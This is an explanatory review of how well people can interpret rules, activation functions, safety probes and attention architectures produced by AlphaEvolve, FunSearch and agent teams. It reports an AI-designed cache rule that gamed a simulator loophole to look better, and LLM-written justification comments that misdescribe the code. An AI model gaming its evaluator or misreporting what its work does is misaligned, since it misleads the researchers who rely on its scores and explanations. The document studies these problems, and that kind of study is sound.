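For items between 20 and 100, the best version had *a* = 5 and *b* = 24. It used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than best-fit. For the Weibull lists, the best version had *a* = 1 and *b* = 21. It used 0.12% fewer bins than c14, 0.15% fewer than EoH and 3.39% fewer than best-fit. Tuning the two numbers took a few minutes on a laptop.

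The margins over c14 and EoH are tiny, and Herrmann and Pallez chose *a* and *b* separately for each distribution by trying many combinations. More importantly, a much simpler rule with only these two numbers can match c14's performance, so almost everything that makes c14 hard to understand is unnecessary for performing that well.

But they concede that knowing something better than best-fit existed may have helped them. They also found no earlier research on these distributions, so there was no specialised human rule for FunSearch to beat. The search usefully showed that best-fit can be improved on for such lists, but in the case of c14 it gave little insight into how.

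### Where the rules stop working

An explanation should also help people predict when a rule will fail. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) provide a way to check this in *Beyond the Hype*, where they ran five rules evolved with language models and five classic rules on 6,064 packing problems from 12 collections, most of which had little in common with the training lists.

Best-fit came first, using on average 5.85% more bins than a simple lower bound. The c12 rule came second and EoH eighth. The c14 rule came last with an excess of 113%, so it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. On Weibull lists of 10,000 items like those it had evolved on, its excess was only 0.37%, compared with 4.00% for best-fit. Sim and colleagues also used a standard tuning program to adjust the constants in the evolved rules, but this hardly changed the results across the whole collection.

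The explanation of c12 fits its good ranking. Many of the test problems have bins with a capacity of 1,000 or far more, where a gap of 8 to 21 units seldom occurs. The rule then acts almost like first-fit, a sound general method. The summary of c14 does not help predict its collapse, because Herrmann and Pallez derived the summary from the rule's behaviour at one capacity and on one distribution.

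In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) found failures, even on the kind of data used in the search, that the average score did not show. They had Claude Opus 5 write rules for admitting requests to a graphics processor with limited capacity. Each request has a value, and the rule must accept or reject it without knowing how many more will come. They compared these rules with accepting requests in order of arrival.

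Rules selected for their average improvement over this baseline gained 29.8% on later data. But they did worse than the baseline on 7.5% of the request streams, and across the worst 5% of streams they lost 9.2% on average. The losses were concentrated in short streams, and Karimi and colleagues could explain why from the code. The rules rejected low-value requests to wait for better ones, which never came in a short stream. c12 takes the same risk when it opens a bin early.

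They then changed the score to the average result on the worst 5% of streams, measured against the baseline. The search now produced rules that limit how many requests they reject early on. The average gain fell to 12.3%, but fewer than 0.01% of streams did worse than before. So people can explain a program selected by a statistical score, and the explanation can show what is wrong with the score.

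### Routing code that experts could read but not fully explain

The bin-packing rules are a few lines long, while *VRPAgent* (Hottung, Berto and colleagues, 2025) evolved small C++ programs for vehicle routing, the task of planning low-cost delivery routes for a set of customers. A fixed program written by people repeatedly removes some customers from the routes and puts them back one at a time, each where it adds the least cost. The language model writes the two parts that decide which customers to remove and in what order to put them back.

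The score was the average route cost on 64 test problems plus a small penalty for every line of code. The programs beat SISRs, a leading hand-designed method, by 0.1 to 0.3% on average. Doubling the length penalty cut the programs' length by about half and made the routes only marginally worse. Much of the code in the longer programs therefore had little effect on route quality.

Three of the paper's coauthors, who have 8 to 18 years of experience writing such methods, reviewed the best program for each of three routing problems and found the code well structured and generally easy to read. But a language model had already tidied the code by adding comments and splitting it into clearer functions. Hottung and colleagues don't present the review as a scientific study, and they write that they are "unable to fully answer" how the code achieves such good results.

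The programs consist largely of simple rules and choose among them at random. For example, the program for trucks with limited capacity can put customers back in order of demand, distance from the depot or several other criteria. Hottung and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and ran each reduced program ten times on 500 problems. The table shows three of the results for the truck program. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the removal had no effect.

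| Version | Average cost (lower is better) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 36.704 | |
| Without removing customers near those already removed | 37.720 | 0.002 |
| Without ordering by angle around the depot | 36.705 | 0.43 |
| Without ordering by a chain of nearest neighbours | 36.701 | 0.04 |

Of the 33 such removals across the three programs, 13 made the results significantly worse, 18 had no statistically significant effect and two made the results slightly better. The two improvements may well be luck, since 33 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce one or two false alarms. A part whose removal has no measurable effect may still be useful, because other rules can take over when it is gone.

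The tests also give some idea of how far expert reading can be trusted. One reviewer picked out two ordering rules as apparently new. The first measures how close the removed customers are to each other, and deleting it made the routes only about 0.01% worse. The second blends several normalised attributes of a customer. The reviewer thought it well motivated, but deleting it made no detectable difference (*p* = 1).

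In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience using AlphaEvolve to design rules for which data a processor should keep in its fast memory. They limited the length of the code, which made the results easier to explain, but they still needed ablations to find out where their main design's gains came from. Two of the design's four new mechanisms provided most of the improvement, and the other two helped only marginally and only in combination with the rest.

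Another design by Gupta and colleagues seemed to beat the best existing rule by 3 to 4%. But it exploited a loophole in the simulator that made some data waiting to be written to memory disappear, which saved the processor a lot of work. They had to understand the design to discover that its advantage was not real.

A score can rank programs without showing what makes the best one good. *TRACE* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by also feeding the search information from the system's logs, such as each processor's speed and energy use. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to write programs that imitate players in a game. It examines the simplest programs that fit the data well and treats them as hypotheses about the players, not established explanations. It is sensible to treat most readable programs with high scores the same way.

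### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

Google has used one such program on a very large scale. Its data centres constantly have to assign computing jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory may still have processor capacity that no job can use. AlphaEvolve evolved a new scoring rule for choosing the machine. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory, the rule is

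score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines whose free resources have the same proportions as the job. Placing the job on such a machine keeps those proportions the same, so the machine is less likely to run out of one resource while it still has some of the other.

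Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free scores −3. A machine with 40 cores and 32 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would take half of its free memory but only a tenth of its free cores.

The other two terms are more surprising. A machine with exactly 4 cores and 16 GB free fits perfectly but scores only −4, while one with 16 cores and 64 GB free scores −2.5. Among machines with the right proportions, the emptiest scores highest, which is the opposite of best-fit. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads but don't explain why favoring empty machines suits those workloads.

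They tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then deployed it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements there confirmed the gain. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year.

Novikov and colleagues chose the rule over a deep reinforcement learning approach, in which a trained neural network would have made the decision. The rule performed better, and they also thought it was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer who wonders why a job went to a certain machine can find out by calculating the scores.

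The argument holds without an explanation of the rule. Google could measure whether the rule worked, and the scheduler applies it only to machines that can already run the job, so a bad choice wastes resources but doesn't break anything. An explanation would be more valuable if the mix of jobs changed and engineers had to decide in advance whether to keep the rule.

### What changes without an exact check

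People could read all of these programs, so replacing the exact check with a score reduced readability little. Predictability varied much more, from high for c12 and the data centre rule to very low for c14. The type of score can't explain the difference between c12 and c14, because both came from the same system and were selected by average performance. Size can't explain it either, because c14 is shorter. In FunSearch, the score gave a clear rule no advantage over an obscure one that packed equally well.

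The largest loss was in explaining why the program works. The explanation for AlphaDev's sort holds for any three numbers, but the explanation for c12 includes facts about the items, such as their minimum size and how many will arrive, so the code alone is not enough to explain it.

It is also harder to tell which parts of a program matter, because no exact check can show whether removing a part made a difference. Testing each of the 33 removals in the routing programs took ten runs on 500 problems at a minute per problem, or about 83 hours of processor time. More than half of the results were still inconclusive.

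A program chosen by a statistical score can still have a full explanation. The list that Nikoleit and colleagues simplified to sixths and sevenths had also won on such a score, an average over 10,000 random shuffles. After that, they no longer needed the score because the problem's structure allowed a proof.

The two groups of cases also differ in other ways, so relying on a score may not explain the whole loss of legibility. Mathematicians had worked on cap sets and matrix multiplication for decades and had plenty of theory for interpreting a new result, while Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on the packing problems that FunSearch was given. The routing programs also combine many overlapping rules, whereas the three-element sort uses a single trick. Some of the difficulty in explaining the routing programs probably comes from how their rules interact, and would remain even if every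 measurement were exact.

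## What did AlphaEvolve produce when it designed parts of neural networks?

Two Google DeepMind studies allow a more direct comparison because they used AlphaEvolve, the system that found the 48-row multiplication table and the data centre rule, to design neural network components. One study searched for activation functions and the other for small classifiers that monitor a language model.

### From ReLU to ever stranger functions

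ReLU is a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for replacements meant to help networks handle inputs unlike their training data.

The search started from ReLU and evolved new functions written in Python. The evaluator put each new function into a small network with three layers of 64 units and trained the network for 50 steps on a synthetic task, such as fitting random polynomials, products of sine waves or formulas from physics. The training inputs might lie between 0 and 0.5 and the test inputs between 0.5 and 1. Functions with lower error on the test inputs scored higher. A hard limit on arithmetic operations was meant to keep the compute needed for training close to what ReLU needs.

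A typical run went through three stages. It first rediscovered functions that people already use, such as GELU and Swish, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. In the second stage, it combined standard pieces such as polynomials and square roots. Vitvitskyi and colleagues found the best balance between laboratory score and usefulness elsewhere at this stage. In the third, the functions soon began to use statistics of the whole batch, the group of training examples that a network processes together, instead of treating each number separately. These functions were elaborate and scored very well in the laboratory, but they had overfitted, meaning that they relied on peculiarities of the synthetic data.

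### Two formulas with a wave in them

Two of the simpler discoveries build on GELU, which multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal random number is below *x*. GELU is close to *x* for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. The new functions are

GELUSine(*x*) = GELU(*x*) + 0.1 sin *x*

GELU-Sinc(*x*) = GELU(*x*) × (1 + sin(π*x*)/(2π*x*))

A few values show what the second one does:

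| *x* | GELU | GELU-Sinc |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 10.5 | 10.50 | 10.66 |

Both formulas are readable, and their mathematical behavior is predictable. When *x* is large and positive, GELU(*x*) is almost equal to *x*, which cancels the *x* in the denominator. GELU-Sinc is then roughly *x* + sin(π*x*)/(2π), a straight line plus a wave of amplitude 0.16. Its slope varies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the function keeps rising. Doubling the wave's amplitude would make the function flat at regularly spaced points.

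Explaining why this wave should improve a network is much harder. Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that sine waves "might allow" a network to store information about its training data and retrieve it outside the training range, because the wave repeats. They leave how this works to future research.

The paper's own measurements give this idea only mixed support. On the synthetic data, inputs to the activation functions ranged from about −2 to 2. GELU-Sinc's wave repeats every 2 units, but GELUSine's repeats about every 6.3, too long to complete a cycle in that range. The search also found GELU-Sinc on random polynomials, which don't repeat.

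*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) provides some outside evidence that sine functions help on periodic tasks. It found that networks with sine activations learn clock-style addition from fewer examples than networks with ReLU or GELU. But the sine networks use a pure sine function, and the task is periodic.

Vitvitskyi and colleagues also varied the multiplier of the sine term in GELUSine and found that 0.1 beat most randomly chosen values on the synthetic data. This shows the search had tuned the multiplier well, but it doesn't explain what the sine term is for.

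### Scores inside and outside the laboratory

The next test was to train standard networks from scratch with each function. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs to classify. CLRS-30 tests whether a network can imitate textbook algorithms, here on inputs of length 64 after training on lengths up to 16. The molecule task is to predict whether a compound inhibits HIV, and the test molecules have structures absent from the training set.

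| Function | Laboratory error (×10⁻³, lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CLRS-30 | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 0.947 | 0.735 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 0.948 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.758 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 0.948 | 0.739 | 0.887 | 0.776 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 0.886 | 0.610 | 0.833 | 0.755 |

GELU-Sinc did best on the two tasks that test performance on unfamiliar inputs, but did slightly worse than GELU on ImageNet. The margins are small and have no error bars, so its advantage over GELU is plausible but uncertain.

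Turbulent had by far the lowest laboratory error of the four and the worst score on every real task. Its formula is

sign(*x*) ln(1 + |*x*|/2) + 0.2 e^(−*z*²/2) sin(2*x*)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations between *x* and the average of the batch. This is still readable, but nobody can calculate the output from *x* alone. If the standard deviation is 1, an input of 1 gives 0.59 in a batch with an average of 1, and 0.43 in a batch with an average of −1.

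Turbulent may have failed outside the laboratory because it depends on the batch. But its logarithm also compresses large inputs, turning 100 into about 3.9, which could cause problems in a deep network. Only an ablation could show which property is responsible.

The most elaborate functions are far longer. One, Symmetric Phase-Flipped, has 18 named constants and switches between two oscillating states. Its error was at most 0.004 on each synthetic dataset, while ReLU's was at least 0.019. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

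Vitvitskyi and colleagues attribute such failures to the use of batch statistics, but in the code they print, only Turbulent uses them. Symmetric Phase-Flipped compares neighbouring units within a single example, so its collapse must have another cause, and people have only a partial explanation of the failures too.

### A probe that picks out one word

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. The model calculates these numbers anyway, so a probe takes far less compute than having a second language model check the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini, Google's language model.

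The probe receives a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The search started from an attention probe, which gives each token a score and a weight and then takes the weighted average of the scores. It does this in several parallel units called heads and adds up their results.

The probes had to learn from short texts but work on texts of up to a million tokens, which is a problem for a weighted average of token scores. If the weights are equal and one token scores 10 while all others score 0, the average is 1 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.01 in a text of 1,000.

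AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs in one run. An early winner replaced the average with the maximum, which is 10 in both texts. Kramár and colleagues had come up with the same idea, which they call MultiMax. AlphaEvolve's version only added learned weights for combining the heads.

People can explain much about this component, including what was wrong with the old design and why the new one avoids the problem. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. On very long inputs, the original probe missed 88% of the requests it should have flagged, while the early winner missed 8%.

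The same reasoning predicts more false positives on longer texts, because each additional token is another chance for a harmless text to score high. The plain, human-designed MultiMax probe did flag 8% of harmless long inputs, while the attention probe flagged none. But AlphaEvolve's version flagged only 1%, which this reasoning doesn't fully explain. Its learned weights or some difference in training may have helped.

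The winner from the end of the run is more complicated. It multiplies each token's scores by a gate, a positive number that also depends on the token. It then takes both the highest score and the negative of the lowest score across the text. During training, one penalty pushes the weights towards zero and another pushes the scores towards measuring different things.

Much of this is still readable in Kramár and colleagues' pseudocode. For instance, the negative of the lowest score is the maximum of the negated scores, so that step is MultiMax again. But nobody can tell from the pseudocode how much the gate or either penalty contributes.

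### What the extra complexity bought

Kramár and colleagues compared the designs by a weighted test error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed request. Their preferred human design averages the scores within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Probe | Test error |
|---|---|
| Attention probe, the starting point | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve, early winner | 2.87% |
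| AlphaEvolve, late winner | 2.53% |
| Preferred human design | 2.64% |

The researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. To see how much luck affected the results, they simulated this selection many times by resampling the trained probes. The late winner beat the attention probe in more than 96% of the simulations. It was about even with the preferred human design, which came out ahead in 51%.

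The late winner beat the early one by 0.34 percentage points. A typical design gained about 0.3 points from choosing the best of 100 seeds instead of an average one. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed requests less weight, the two winners tied at 0.96% and the original attention probe was slightly better at 0.94%. The three also performed almost equally on a collection of public classification tasks, although those tasks do not involve a shift from short to long texts.

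The late design may be slightly better for its intended job, but this is weak evidence that all its additional parts are useful.

Noise also affected the search. The winning designs improved less on the test data than the search's score suggested, so Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in that score came partly from designs that happened to get good seeds. They reduced the problem by training each candidate with several seeds, which took more computation. A noisy score can make a useless addition look like progress, and the next round then builds on that addition.

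### Comments that do not describe the code

AlphaEvolve's programs often come with comments in English, but these don't reliably explain the code. Late in the probe search, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues think the likely cause was a prompt in which they asked the language model for a crazy idea, "something that definitely nobody else would think of". The pseudocode for the final winner contains nothing holographic and no frequencies.

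In the activation function study, the prompt asked for a "Theoretical Justification" of every proposal. The language model duly provided one each time, but several don't fit the code:

- The comment on a function called the Gaussian-Modulated Tangent Unit describes "a series of decaying echoes". The code calculates a single response plus a small multiple of the input.
- The notes on a function that analyses frequencies describe blending the input with an average of its neighbours. The code blends it with a version in which the high frequencies have their phase reversed.
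- According to the comment on GELU-Sinc, the oscillation stays near zero and the function approaches GELU for large inputs. But for large positive inputs the difference from GELU keeps swinging between −0.16 and 0.16.

The comment on GELUSine describes the sine term as a way to help training escape from poor solutions, whereas Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that the term stores information. Both explanations sound reasonable, but neither has been tested directly.

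Such mismatches are unsurprising because the evaluator only runs the code, so a program gets the same score whether its comments are accurate, outdated or false. Vitvitskyi and colleagues accept that the rationales can be questionable but reasonably value them as hypotheses, some of which are easy to test. The GELU-Sinc comment, for example, can be checked with a pocket calculator and is wrong.

### Why the designs became harder to follow

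The most elaborate designs appeared late in both searches. Long searches also make ordinary programs less legible, so the loss of legibility may be due to the length of the search rather than to neural networks.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. None of the runs designed neural components. On mathematical problems, the best program typically grew by a third in length over 100 rounds and ended with 70% more numerical constants. Programs for coding contests stayed about the same size, but they had started out large.

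Much longer runs produce much longer programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve for three months, reports that runs can last several days and that the programs are often thousands of lines long. Scores usually rise quickly at first and then more slowly, and the later gains are sometimes due to chance rather than real progress.

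The problem gets worse when the search can overfit its score. In the activation function study, added complexity kept raising the search score after it had stopped improving results elsewhere. Overfitting also occurs in searches that don't involve neural networks. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored the contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems.

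The prompts probably played a part as well. The probe study used a prompt requesting crazy ideas, and the word "crazy" also appears in the comments on two of the activation functions. A prompt that calls for imagination will produce stranger code than one that calls for brevity. Neither study repeated its search with a different prompt or a cleaner score, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed.

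None of these causes explains why GELU-Sinc is still hard to understand, since it is short, came from the productive middle of the search and did well on new data. The neural setting seems to matter here, because the formula's benefit depends on thousands of weights trained along with it. MultiMax is also a neural component, but people can understand its main advantage without knowing the weights, because a maximum doesn't shrink when the text gets longer, whatever the scores mean.

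People can explain a neural component when it fixes a fault they can describe, but they have much more trouble finding the cause of a general improvement in how well a network learns.

### Stopping early or asking for shorter programs

Stopping early would have lost little in either study. The most useful activation functions came before the elaborate ones, and the early probe was at most slightly worse than the late one. Pelleriti and colleagues found something similar when they took mathematical programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numerical constants, using 24 trials of a standard tuning method. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best program of the whole run, so the later rounds had done little that ordinary tuning could not do.

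It is hard to know when to stop the search, because the score it optimises keeps improving. Vitvitskyi and colleagues could identify the best stage only by trying the functions on other tasks. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with short runs and tracking measures that the search does not optimise. This takes extra computation, but it gives people a reason to prefer the simpler program.

Another option is to include simplicity in the score. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* did this when using AlphaEvolve to model rock-paper-scissors players. It measured complexity using Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand from the number and variety of its operations and variables. Many programs predicted the players' moves about equally well but differed widely in complexity, so the researchers could choose the simplest program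 whose score was within 0.005 of the best. Similarly, Hottung and colleagues halved the length of their routing programs with almost no loss in performance by using a stronger length penalty.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve can also count differences in program length as variety. This helps keep different kinds of programs in the database, but it does not favour short ones. The limit on arithmetic in the activation function study did not keep the code simple either. One of the late functions runs a set of coupled equations ten times for every input.

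A length penalty would probably have removed that function and Symmetric Phase-Flipped. It would have been less effective against Turbulent, which fits on one line but failed outside the laboratory, and against c14, the short but opaque bin-packing rule. It would not have changed GELU-Sinc, which is easy to read but has no good explanation.

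## Can people explain the architectures that AI agents have designed?

AlphaEvolve's activation functions and probes were single parts for networks that people had designed. Other AI agents have designed whole layers and architectures. Two of the best-documented searches both started from linear attention with a memory that follows the delta rule.

### A memory that stores only its errors

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size memory, a matrix *S*, which it updates once per token. From each token, the layer calculates a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, each a list of numbers. The key works like a label, the value is the information to store under that label, and the query is the label to look up.

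The simplest version adds every new association to the memory and reads the memory by multiplying it with the query:

*S*_new = *S* + *k v*ᵀ, answer = *S*ᵀ*q*

Suppose the layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0), and later stores 8 under the same key. Looking up (1, 0) now returns 13, because nothing removed the 5.

The delta rule fixes this. The layer first looks up what the memory already returns for the key, and then stores only the difference:

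*S*_new = *S* + β *k* (*v* − *S*ᵀ*k*)ᵀ

The term *v* − *S*ᵀ*k* is the prediction error, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. In the example, the memory returns 5, the error is 3, and with β = 1 the next lookup returns 8.

Overlapping keys still interfere with each other. If the layer now stores 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the lookup for (1, 0) drops from 8 to 6.32. Later designs therefore add gates, learned multipliers that control what the layer forgets or writes. People understand the delta rule itself very well, because each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error.

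### ASI-Arch and its routers

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of language model agents that rewrote the layer of DeltaNet, a human-designed network based on the delta rule. One agent proposed a change and wrote the code, another trained the model and fixed errors, and a third analysed the results. The agents could also use summaries of nearly 100 human-written papers about linear attention.

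The team ran 1,773 experiments on models with about 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet on both training loss and benchmarks. It dropped those that were too large or complicated, trained about 150 of the rest with 340 million weights each, and counted 105 winners.

The search ranked designs by the average of three numbers:

fitness = ⅓ (loss score + benchmark score + judge's score)

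The first two parts of the score depended on the improvement over DeltaNet. The third came from a language model that graded each design for qualities such as novelty and complexity, on a scale where DeltaNet got 5 and the later Gated DeltaNet got 10. This grade was meant to keep the search from improving the numbers without producing better architectures. But it also meant that a third of the score rewarded designs for looking sensible to a language model, whether or not they worked for a sensible reason.

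The paper has changed since its first version, which counted 106 winners from about 400 retested designs. The revised results leave out SpectralContextMixer, whose small model had a much higher training loss than DeltaNet (5.15 against 4.57). The revision also tests the five finalists with 1.3 billion weights, whereas the largest models in the first version had 340 million.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) evidently describes the same runs as ASI-Arch, with the same 1,773 rounds, 105 winners, five finalists and final scores, so it does not independently confirm the result. The two papers also give different amounts of training text for the largest models in the final test, 15 billion tokens in the revised ASI-Arch paper and 100 billion in *ASI-Evolve*.

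Most of the winners have names containing "Gate", "Router" or "Fusion", and the names are accurate. A typical design keeps the delta-rule memory and puts other paths beside it. One path blends the last few tokens, another blends a longer stretch, and a third copies the input unchanged. A router then decides how much each path contributes. The finalists differ mainly in the router:

| Design | How its router works | Reason offered |
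|---|---|---|
| PathGateFusionNet | Divides the output between copying and context, then divides the context share among the other paths | Balances local and long-range information |
| ContentSharpRouter | Learns how decisive each choice between paths should be | Stops one path from taking over too early |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | Gives every path its own gate | Allows several paths to be fully active at once |
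| HierGateNet | Guarantees each path a learned minimum share | Keeps the long-range memory in use |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | Sets the shares separately for every token and penalises relying on one path | Gives fine control without losing paths |

FusionGatedFIRNet has the clearest rationale for its design. It gives each path a separate gate, whereas a standard router uses a softmax, which turns the paths' scores into shares that add up to 1. If the local and long-range paths both score 0, the softmax gives each 50%. Raising the local path's score to 2 gives it 88% and cuts the long-range path to 12%, even though the long-range path's score hasn't changed. With separate gates, the local gate rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and the long-range gate stays at 0.5.

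That account of the router is correct, and anyone can predict the router's behavior from the formula. But it may not explain why FusionGatedFIRNet scores well. To judge what a module contributed, ASI-Arch's analyst compared each design with its parent and siblings in the family tree. Liu, Nan and colleagues regard this as similar to an ablation, but related designs can differ in several ways at once, whereas an ablation of the gates would change only the gates and retrain the model.

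### How lucky is the best of 1,773?

Before anyone explains why a design won, it is worth asking how well a design could score by luck.

Suppose all 1,773 designs were equally good, and each score was their shared quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that one score is less than *x* standard deviations above the average. All *n* scores stay below *x* with probability Φ(*x*)ⁿ, so for large *n* the expected height of the best score is

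∫₀^∞ (1 − Φ(*x*)ⁿ) d*x*

For *n* = 1,773, this is about 3.4 standard deviations. As a rough check, about one normal score in 3,000 is above 3.4, so there is a 45% chance that at least one of 1,773 scores is.

The small models answered only 500 questions from each benchmark. If the answers were independent, each design's reported average over the seven benchmarks would have a sampling error of about 0.8 percentage points. The best of 1,773 equally good designs would look 2.8 points better than average by chance. The true figure could be lower because all the designs were tested on the same questions, or higher because the random seed adds noise.

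When researchers retrain a winning design with a new random seed, its new score matches its true quality on average, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. But a retest can't correct an error that affects both tests, such as comparing the design with the same baseline from an unlucky run. If researchers retest many designs and report only the best result, some of the inflation returns. Through luck alone, the best of 105 equally good designs scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of five about 1.2.

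Among the 105 winners in ASI-Arch's published scores, a top benchmark score at the small size did not visibly predict the score at the larger size, which shows how much of the early ranking was luck. HyenaMAFR had the highest small-scale score, 4.1 points above Gated DeltaNet. At 340 million weights its lead was 1.3 points, slightly below the winners' average lead. The ten winners with the highest small-scale scores averaged 43.45% at the larger size, the same as all 105 winners.

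The lead over DeltaNet is harder to dismiss. At 340 million weights, the 105 designs beat it by an average of 2.3 points. That figure is too high because it includes only designs that passed the test, all compared with the same baseline run. At 1.3 billion weights, the five finalists led by 0.07 to 0.97 points.

Leads of that size are unreliable. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.9 points at 340 million weights but trailed it by 0.6 at 1.3 billion. Most of that deficit came from BoolQ, a single set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 6.6 points lower.

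Perplexity is a steadier measure because it averages over many token predictions. It is roughly the number of likely candidates a model has for the next word, so lower is better. On text from Wikipedia, all five finalists had lower perplexity than any of the three human designs in the comparison, though HierGateNet's was only 0.01 lower than that of the best human design.

Adding gated local paths to DeltaNet probably does help it predict text. That is plausible because a fixed-size memory has to compress recent words along with everything else, and a separate path can keep them available. But the evidence supports an explanation only for this family of designs, not a separate one for each router. PathGateFusionNet came first among the finalists at 340 million weights in the first version of the paper, but fourth at 1.3 billion.

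Liu, Nan and colleagues also ran a shortened search twice more, with 120 results each time, and the best scores differed by only 3.4%. This is good evidence that the search reliably raises its own score, but it doesn't show whether any particular design deserves its rank. The language model judge still supplies a third of the score. Xu and colleagues add that the scoring formula shrank differences in performance more and more as the search went on, so later choices depended more on subjective quality.

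### Context-First DeltaNet

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) offers a better candidate for an explanation. The team gave sixteen AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering and streaming algorithms. In 80 rounds, the agents produced 63 fully evaluated variations on Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN) scored highest.

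CFDN supplements the matrix memory with a vector. The matrix's output depends on the query, while the vector adds the same amount to every output. This resembles fitting a straight line *y* = *a* + *bx*, with the vector as the constant *a* and the matrix as the slope *b*.

For each token, the two memories jointly predict the value. The layer corrects the vector first, calculates the error that remains, and then corrects the matrix. Without the gates, the forgetting and a learned shift of the keys, and with keys of length 1, the update has four steps:

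1. error = value − (vector's contribution + matrix's contribution)
2. increase the vector's contribution by ρ × error
3. remaining error = (1 − ρ) × error
4. increase the matrix's contribution for this key by (1 − ρ) × remaining error

The number ρ is learned. It starts at 1/128 and always stays below 1/8. The following example uses ρ = 0.1, empty memories and two keys, A and B, that don't overlap:

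| Step | Error | Vector's contribution | Matrix's contribution | Answer for A | Answer for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store 10 under A | 10 | 1 | 8.1 for A | 9.1 | 1 |
| Store 12 under B | 11 | 2.1 | 8.91 for B | 10.2 | 11.01 |

After two tokens, the layer would return 2.1 for a key it has never seen, whereas a plain delta-rule memory would return 0. If most values are near 10, the vector gradually becomes a sensible default and the matrix can store the exceptions.

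In this example, the order of the updates changes how much the vector affects other answers. If the matrix went first, it would correct 9 of the initial error of 10, and the vector would correct a tenth of the remaining 1. The answer for A would be 9.1 either way, but the vector would add only 0.1 to every other answer instead of 1. In this simplified version, updating the vector first makes the shared memory learn 1/ρ times as much from each error, and a reader can work that out without training a model.

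The effect on the matrix is smaller. The extra step reduces what the matrix receives by a fraction ρ, compared with correcting both memories from the same original error, and ρ is less than 1% at the start of training. Even with the gates and shifted keys, the reduction can't exceed about a sixth, so it isn't obvious that it should noticeably improve a language model.

Liu, An and colleagues attribute the benefit to giving shared information priority, which leaves the matrix to represent what is specific to each key. A comparison between two versions of the design gives this some support, and is the closest thing to an ablation of the central idea. The earlier version corrected the matrix first, which improved perplexity but worsened common-sense reasoning and retrieval. An agent with a background in predictive representations took this as a sign that the wrong memory was absorbing the error,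 and reversed the order.

### Is CFDN really better?

CFDN was selected for its score of 1.04, which is weak evidence that it is better than the baseline. The score is the average of the improvements in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval, each divided by a scale based on how much that measure varied in preliminary experiments. If each scale equals one standard deviation of noise and the three measures vary independently, the best of 63 designs no better than the baseline would be expected to score about 1.3 by luck.

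Its retrieval score was also misleading. To save time, the search used a test that gave the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicted each later one. On the simplest task with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN passed 98% of these tests and Gated DeltaNet-2 passed 25%. When the models had to write the answers themselves, CFDN passed 1% and Gated DeltaNet-2 passed 19%. CFDN did much better on some harder retrieval tasks, so its average was still higher.

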